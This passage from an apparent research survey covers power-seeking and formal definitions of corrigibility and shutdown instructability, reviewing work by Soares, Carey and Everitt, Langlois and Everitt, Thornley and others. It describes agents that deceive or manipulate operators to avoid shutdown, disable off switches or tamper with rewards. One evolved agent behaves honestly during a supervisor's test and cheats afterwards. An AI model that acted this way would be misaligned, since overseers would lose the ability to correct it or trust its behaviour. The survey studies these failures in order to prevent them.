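Tarsney had already shown that without knowing something about an agent's goals, we often cannot say which of two situations gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice. He argues that this matters less when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no situation is better than absolute power, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good.

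How much an agent should risk to gain absolute power depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose success would bring its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the agent expects 0.3 without trying, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 30%, but if it expects 0.9, it should try only when the chance is above 90%. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about systems capable enough to have a good chance of gaining something like total control. It may predict little about systems that live among many rivals, as people do, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life.

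Tarsney leaves several gaps in the argument. One agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, though Tarsney suggests that if we are ignorant of its preferences, we should think it equally likely to enjoy doing so. Most importantly, he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

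### Evidence from trained models

Thorstad offers a little evidence about language models. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. He also asked about a known failure in which a simple game-playing agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. GPT-4o said this would be a poor strategy.

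These answers show that the model understood the purpose of the instructions, which the simple agents in most examples of misdirected goals could not do. They are weaker evidence about how a model acts. For example, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes sometimes picked up a key that opened nothing.

*The Veto Variable* (September 2026) lists three settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies with symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. The paper describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as analytic, not experimental, and treats it as an open question whether the most advanced trained models represent shutdown internally as a cost.

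The theorems are about proportions, so a single model's response to shutdown would neither confirm nor refute them. To test Turner and Tadepalli's version, researchers could train many copies of a network on shuffled versions of the same rewards and count how many avoid shutdown. In the hallway example, at least three-quarters should avoid it if training is as retargetable as Turner and Tadepalli suppose. To test Krakovna and Kramar's version, researchers would keep the training rewards fixed, vary only the random starting weights, and put each network in a situation unlike any it had seen. If most of the networks then did the same thing, whether they avoided shutdown or accepted it, that would count against the idea that training picks a goal at random.

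## Corrigibility and shutdown as formal properties

Designers want systems that accept shutdown, but to build or test one, they have to define what accepting shutdown involves. Leaving the off switch alone is not enough, because a system might still talk its operators out of using the switch or leave a copy of itself running elsewhere.

### Three informal notions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. At a minimum, such a system:

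- tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

"Corrigibility" then studies a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The goal is a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, gives it no reason to prevent or cause the press, makes it build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise leaves it to do its task. The obvious attempt rewards the agent for the task if nobody presses the button and gives it a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does.

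Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task is worth 10 to the agent, that it gets c if the programmers press the button, and that they will press it with probability 0.5. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected utility is 5 + 0.5c. If it deceives the programmers, the task's value falls to 9 and the probability of a press falls to 0.1, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c. Deception is therefore better for the agent if c is below 7.75. If it alarms them instead, the task's value also falls to 9 but the probability rises to 0.9, which is better for the agent than not interfering if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds always exist for these two kinds of action. Setting c to 10, the most the agent could get from its task, removes both incentives in this example. But Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all their requirements.

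Paul Christiano used "corrigibility" more broadly, to mean a system's general disposition to help its operators stay in control, for example by keeping them informed and helping them find its mistakes. How the system responds to a shutdown button is only one example of this disposition.

Alexander Turner's 2020 notion of non-obstruction is defined by results. A system is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves people at least as able to achieve each of those goals as they would have been without it. A system that hid somewhere remote and didn't interfere with anyone would qualify even if nobody could correct it. But a system might not qualify if it acted too fast for anyone to correct it in time, even if it never resisted correction. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason for wanting corrigibility, and Michael Dennis replied that corrigibility might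 be the only way to get non-obstruction.

### Shutdown instructability

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) expresses these ideas in a causal influence diagram with two decisions and the path D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U. D₁ is what the agent does before the human gives an instruction, H is the instruction, and D₂ is the agent's response. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the agent and any agents it has created have shut down. U is the human's utility, not the agent's, with 0 as a neutral level. Separating D₂ from S allows for an agent that tries to obey but can't, because it has already released a copy that won't stop.

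A policy π is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent would shut down if asked, including in situations where the human would not in fact ask.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, if E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa], then H = 0. Here pa is what the human knows, and U_{S=0} is the utility if the agent were shut down. The human therefore asks for shutdown whenever the agent's actual behaviour would be worse than shutdown.
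- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down does not leave the human below the neutral level.

Without the caution condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If it had taken over a hospital's records and nobody else could read them, a vigilant human might never ask it to stop.

An instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. When continuing would be worse for the human than shutdown, the human requests shutdown and the agent complies. In all other situations, the outcome is at least as good for the human as shutdown. The policy's expected utility is therefore at least E[U_{S=0}], and caution ensures that this is at least 0.

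Carey and Everitt also define a property that does not depend on instructions. A policy is shutdown aligned if, for everything the human might know,

E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa] implies P(S = 0 | pa) = 1.

An agent that is certain to shut down gives exactly the utility of shutdown, so the two sides of this formula can't both be true. The definition therefore means that the agent never does worse, in expectation, than shutdown would.

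A policy is non-obstructive for a list of possible changes in the human's values if E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] after every one of them. Each change consists of a new function for U and a new function for H, since a change in the human's values may also change their requests.

### A chat bot that does the opposite

In Carey and Everitt's example, a user is equally likely to value or dislike talking to a chat bot. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who dislikes it, and stopping is worth 0. Users ask the bot to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation, unless the bot manipulates them into asking for the reverse of what they want. All three policies below are cautious, because stopping is always worth 0.

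| Policy | Expected utility | Obedient | Vigilant user | Instructable | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone and obey | 1/2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Manipulate and obey | −1/2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Manipulate and do the opposite | 1/2 | no | yes | no | yes |

The third bot reverses the user's wishes and then reverses the request, so it stops exactly when the user wants it to. It is shutdown aligned but not shutdown instructable. The user counts as vigilant even though they are manipulated, because the definition depends on what the bot will actually do, and this bot never continues when it should stop.

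Now suppose the user means what they ask for, so that carrying on is worth 1 if they asked for it and −1 if they asked the bot to stop. The third bot carries on only when told to stop, so its expected utility is −1/2, below the 0 from shutting down. (The paper prints −1, which does not affect the conclusion.) The first bot still gets 1/2. The third bot had served the user only because its theory of what the user wanted happened to be right.

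### Which property implies which

Every instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the reverse holds only in part. A shutdown-aligned policy is weakly instructable, meaning that it obeys the requests the human actually makes, if the agent doesn't always shut down, controls whether shutdown happens, is cautious, and is uncertain about the human's values. Uncertainty here means that when the human asks for shutdown, or isn't vigilant, the agent can't rule out that shutdown is better than carrying on. The third chat bot fails the uncertainty condition because it can work out exactly what the user wants from the request it has distorted.

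The main theorem concerns Turner's and Dennis's suggestions. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. The theorem is restricted to these changes because an obedient agent can't help someone whose wishes change and who then stops paying attention. Carey and Everitt prove that full obedience is necessary by taking any situation in which the agent would ignore a request and imagining a human who would make the request there and suffer enormously if it were ignored.

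This partly confirms Dennis's guess, but for a modified version of non-obstruction. Turner compared switching a system on with leaving it off, whereas the formal version compares carrying on with shutting down after D₁. If a bot emptied the user's bank account in its first move, the user would bear that loss whether the bot then carried on or shut down, so the bot could still be non-obstructive. Requiring caution would exclude such a bot, but the theorem doesn't require it.

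### The verdict on earlier algorithms

Carey and Everitt used their definitions to compare three existing proposals for keeping humans in control. The first, utility indifference, develops the idea of setting c at just the right level. It gives the agent enough utility for being shut down that a shutdown request leaves it no worse off. This removes the instrumental control incentive on the request, but it also makes the agent choose its first action as though no request could come. The agent therefore has no reason to keep its off switch working or to avoid creating agents that ignore the switch. Utility indifference guarantees weak instructability only under strong assumptions, including that an agent indifferent to shutdown will leave the human vigilant.

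Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) instead chooses the policy that maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)],

where R^N rewards the task and R^S rewards shutting down. The agent prepares for both instructions but ignores its own influence on which one it gets. It now has a reason to stay able to obey. It still has no reason to inform the human properly, and Carey and Everitt give a case in which both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the operator because manipulation happens to earn extra reward. The operator sometimes fails to ask for shutdown as a result, and ends up worse off than if the agent had shut down. As with the recommender, taking away a reason to influence somebody does not stop the influence.

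The third proposal is the assistance game, in which the agent maximises the human's utility while learning what it is. Such an agent is shutdown aligned if, among other things, it can work out exactly what the human wants from its observations. If its beliefs about people are wrong, it may misread their instructions. In one example, an agent manipulates a person and then corrects for the distortion it expects. If its model of the distortion is wrong, the person's expected utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 with an agent that simply asks and obeys. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) had already shown that programmers' errors in specifying the possible reward functions can remove such an agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. This is a serious weakness because shutdown is largely meant to guard against programmers' errors.

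Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It works by definition if some policy meets all three conditions. But they acknowledge that vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and a programmer who knew that function could just tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human, but existing methods may not ensure vigilance with probability 1.

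### Agents whose actions someone can override

A supervisor may replace a system's action with another instead of asking the system to stop. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether the system learns to avoid this depends on its learning algorithm. The paper adds a rule P_A(a | π, s) to a Markov decision process, giving the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so it covers a supervisor who tests the agent before letting it act.

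Most of the algorithms they study keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of each action in each state. After each step the algorithm moves this estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of a next action, a′. The algorithms differ in which a′ they use:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
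- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was actually carried out, which may be the supervisor's.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa therefore converge to the policy that would be best without any overrides, provided that training tries every action in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, and in some environments it has no stable solution. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, account fully for overrides.

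One experiment distinguishes all these cases. An agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time it gets the one it did not choose. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the real task, a supervisor tests the agent in simulation. If the agent exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. The last column below gives the average undiscounted reward per episode, calculated from these rules.

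| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | real task | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real task | behaves honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs produced these policies. The evolved agent learned to behave well during the test, which let it cheat afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider the first two algorithms arguably preferable, despite their poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

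Ignoring overrides has a drawback, because the mathematics does not distinguish a supervisor's interference from damage the agent does to itself. In another test, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left their off switches alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms disabled the switch and did not drink. The test environments were very small, and the convergence proofs are for algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, which large neural networks do not do.

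Langlois and Everitt describe adapting to overrides as a response incentive on P_A. Kenton and colleagues later corrected the pair's diagram of this by moving the policy to the mechanism variables. In the corrected version, an agent that adapts to overrides has an arrow from the mechanism of the executed action to its decision rule. Evolution strategies produce this arrow, but Q-learning does not, even in the same environment. A modeller who assumes optimal play would always expect the agent to take account of overrides that affect its reward, which is wrong for Q-learning.

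### What is missing from Christiano's notion

Carey and Everitt model a single yes-or-no instruction. They argue that this is probably the key case, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction, and that one can analyse each moment of a longer interaction as its own shutdown problem. But much of what Christiano had in mind happens while a system is running. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off on balance than if it had shut down. Christiano would presumably not say that such an agent keeps its operators in control.

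They also define instructability by behaviour, and only relative to a particular human. Soares and colleagues had asked that a system not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, which would require a definition of intention. A behavioural definition makes the property easier to test, because nobody has to inspect the agent's internals or assume that it maximises a utility function. But an agent can lose the property when a less attentive person takes over, even though its disposition hasn't changed.

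Christiano also claimed that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction". An agent that only roughly shares its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants agents that share them fully, and would prefer to build those, so small errors would tend to correct themselves. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this, describing the basin as an abstract way of talking about engineers repeatedly testing and fixing their designs. The 2023 definitions can't settle the dispute, because a fixed policy either meets them or doesn't. Stating Christiano's claim formally would require a measure of how close an agent is to being corrigible and a model of how it changes over time.

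### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains an impossibility theorem that extends results by Soares and colleagues. The theorem uses Markov decision processes in which the agent can't observe the full state, rather than causal diagrams. The agent can shut down, after which it receives zero reward forever, or tamper with its reward, after which every reward is a constant more than twice as large as any it could normally earn. The theorem states that no single reward function can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every such environment.

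If ordinary rewards are at most 1, the constant is 3 and γ = 0.9, doing the task is worth at most 10, while the rewards after tampering are worth 27. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will therefore prefer tampering to both doing the task and shutdown. The theorem does not cover agents that judge tampering by their current reward function, or agents with several separate objectives.

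The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses narrower requirements, also derived from the 2015 paper. An agent must shut down when someone presses the button, and must not try to cause or prevent the button press. Thornley proposes an agent that compares only histories of the same length. In the earlier example, deceiving the programmers lowers the agent's utility by 1 in the histories where it keeps running and gains nothing in those where it shuts down. The agent therefore won't deceive them, however much doing so would improve its chance of running longer. Like causal indifference, this works by making the agent ignore its influence on whether shutdown happens. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were certain, which can hurt its performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility.

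*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button in Thornley's conditions with any request to shut down, applies the conditions only in specified circumstances, and drops the ban on the agent causing such a request. It drops the ban because an agent might do well to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Carey and Everitt's definition has no such ban either, and allows an agent to manipulate someone into being vigilant if it does enough good to make up for the manipulation.

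Of these later papers, *Corrigibility Transformation* engages most directly with the causal definitions. It takes an existing goal and rewards each action by how well it would have served that goal if the agent had rejected all updates, so the agent gains nothing by actually rejecting them. The resulting goal makes the agent shut down on request and gives it no reason to prevent or cause the request. The paper also considers Carey and Everitt's other requirements, that the human be informed well enough to request shutdown when it would help and that shutdown do no harm, but leaves both to the original goal. If that goal gives the agent no reason to keep its operators informed, the agent will still shut down on request, but the operators may not know when to ask.
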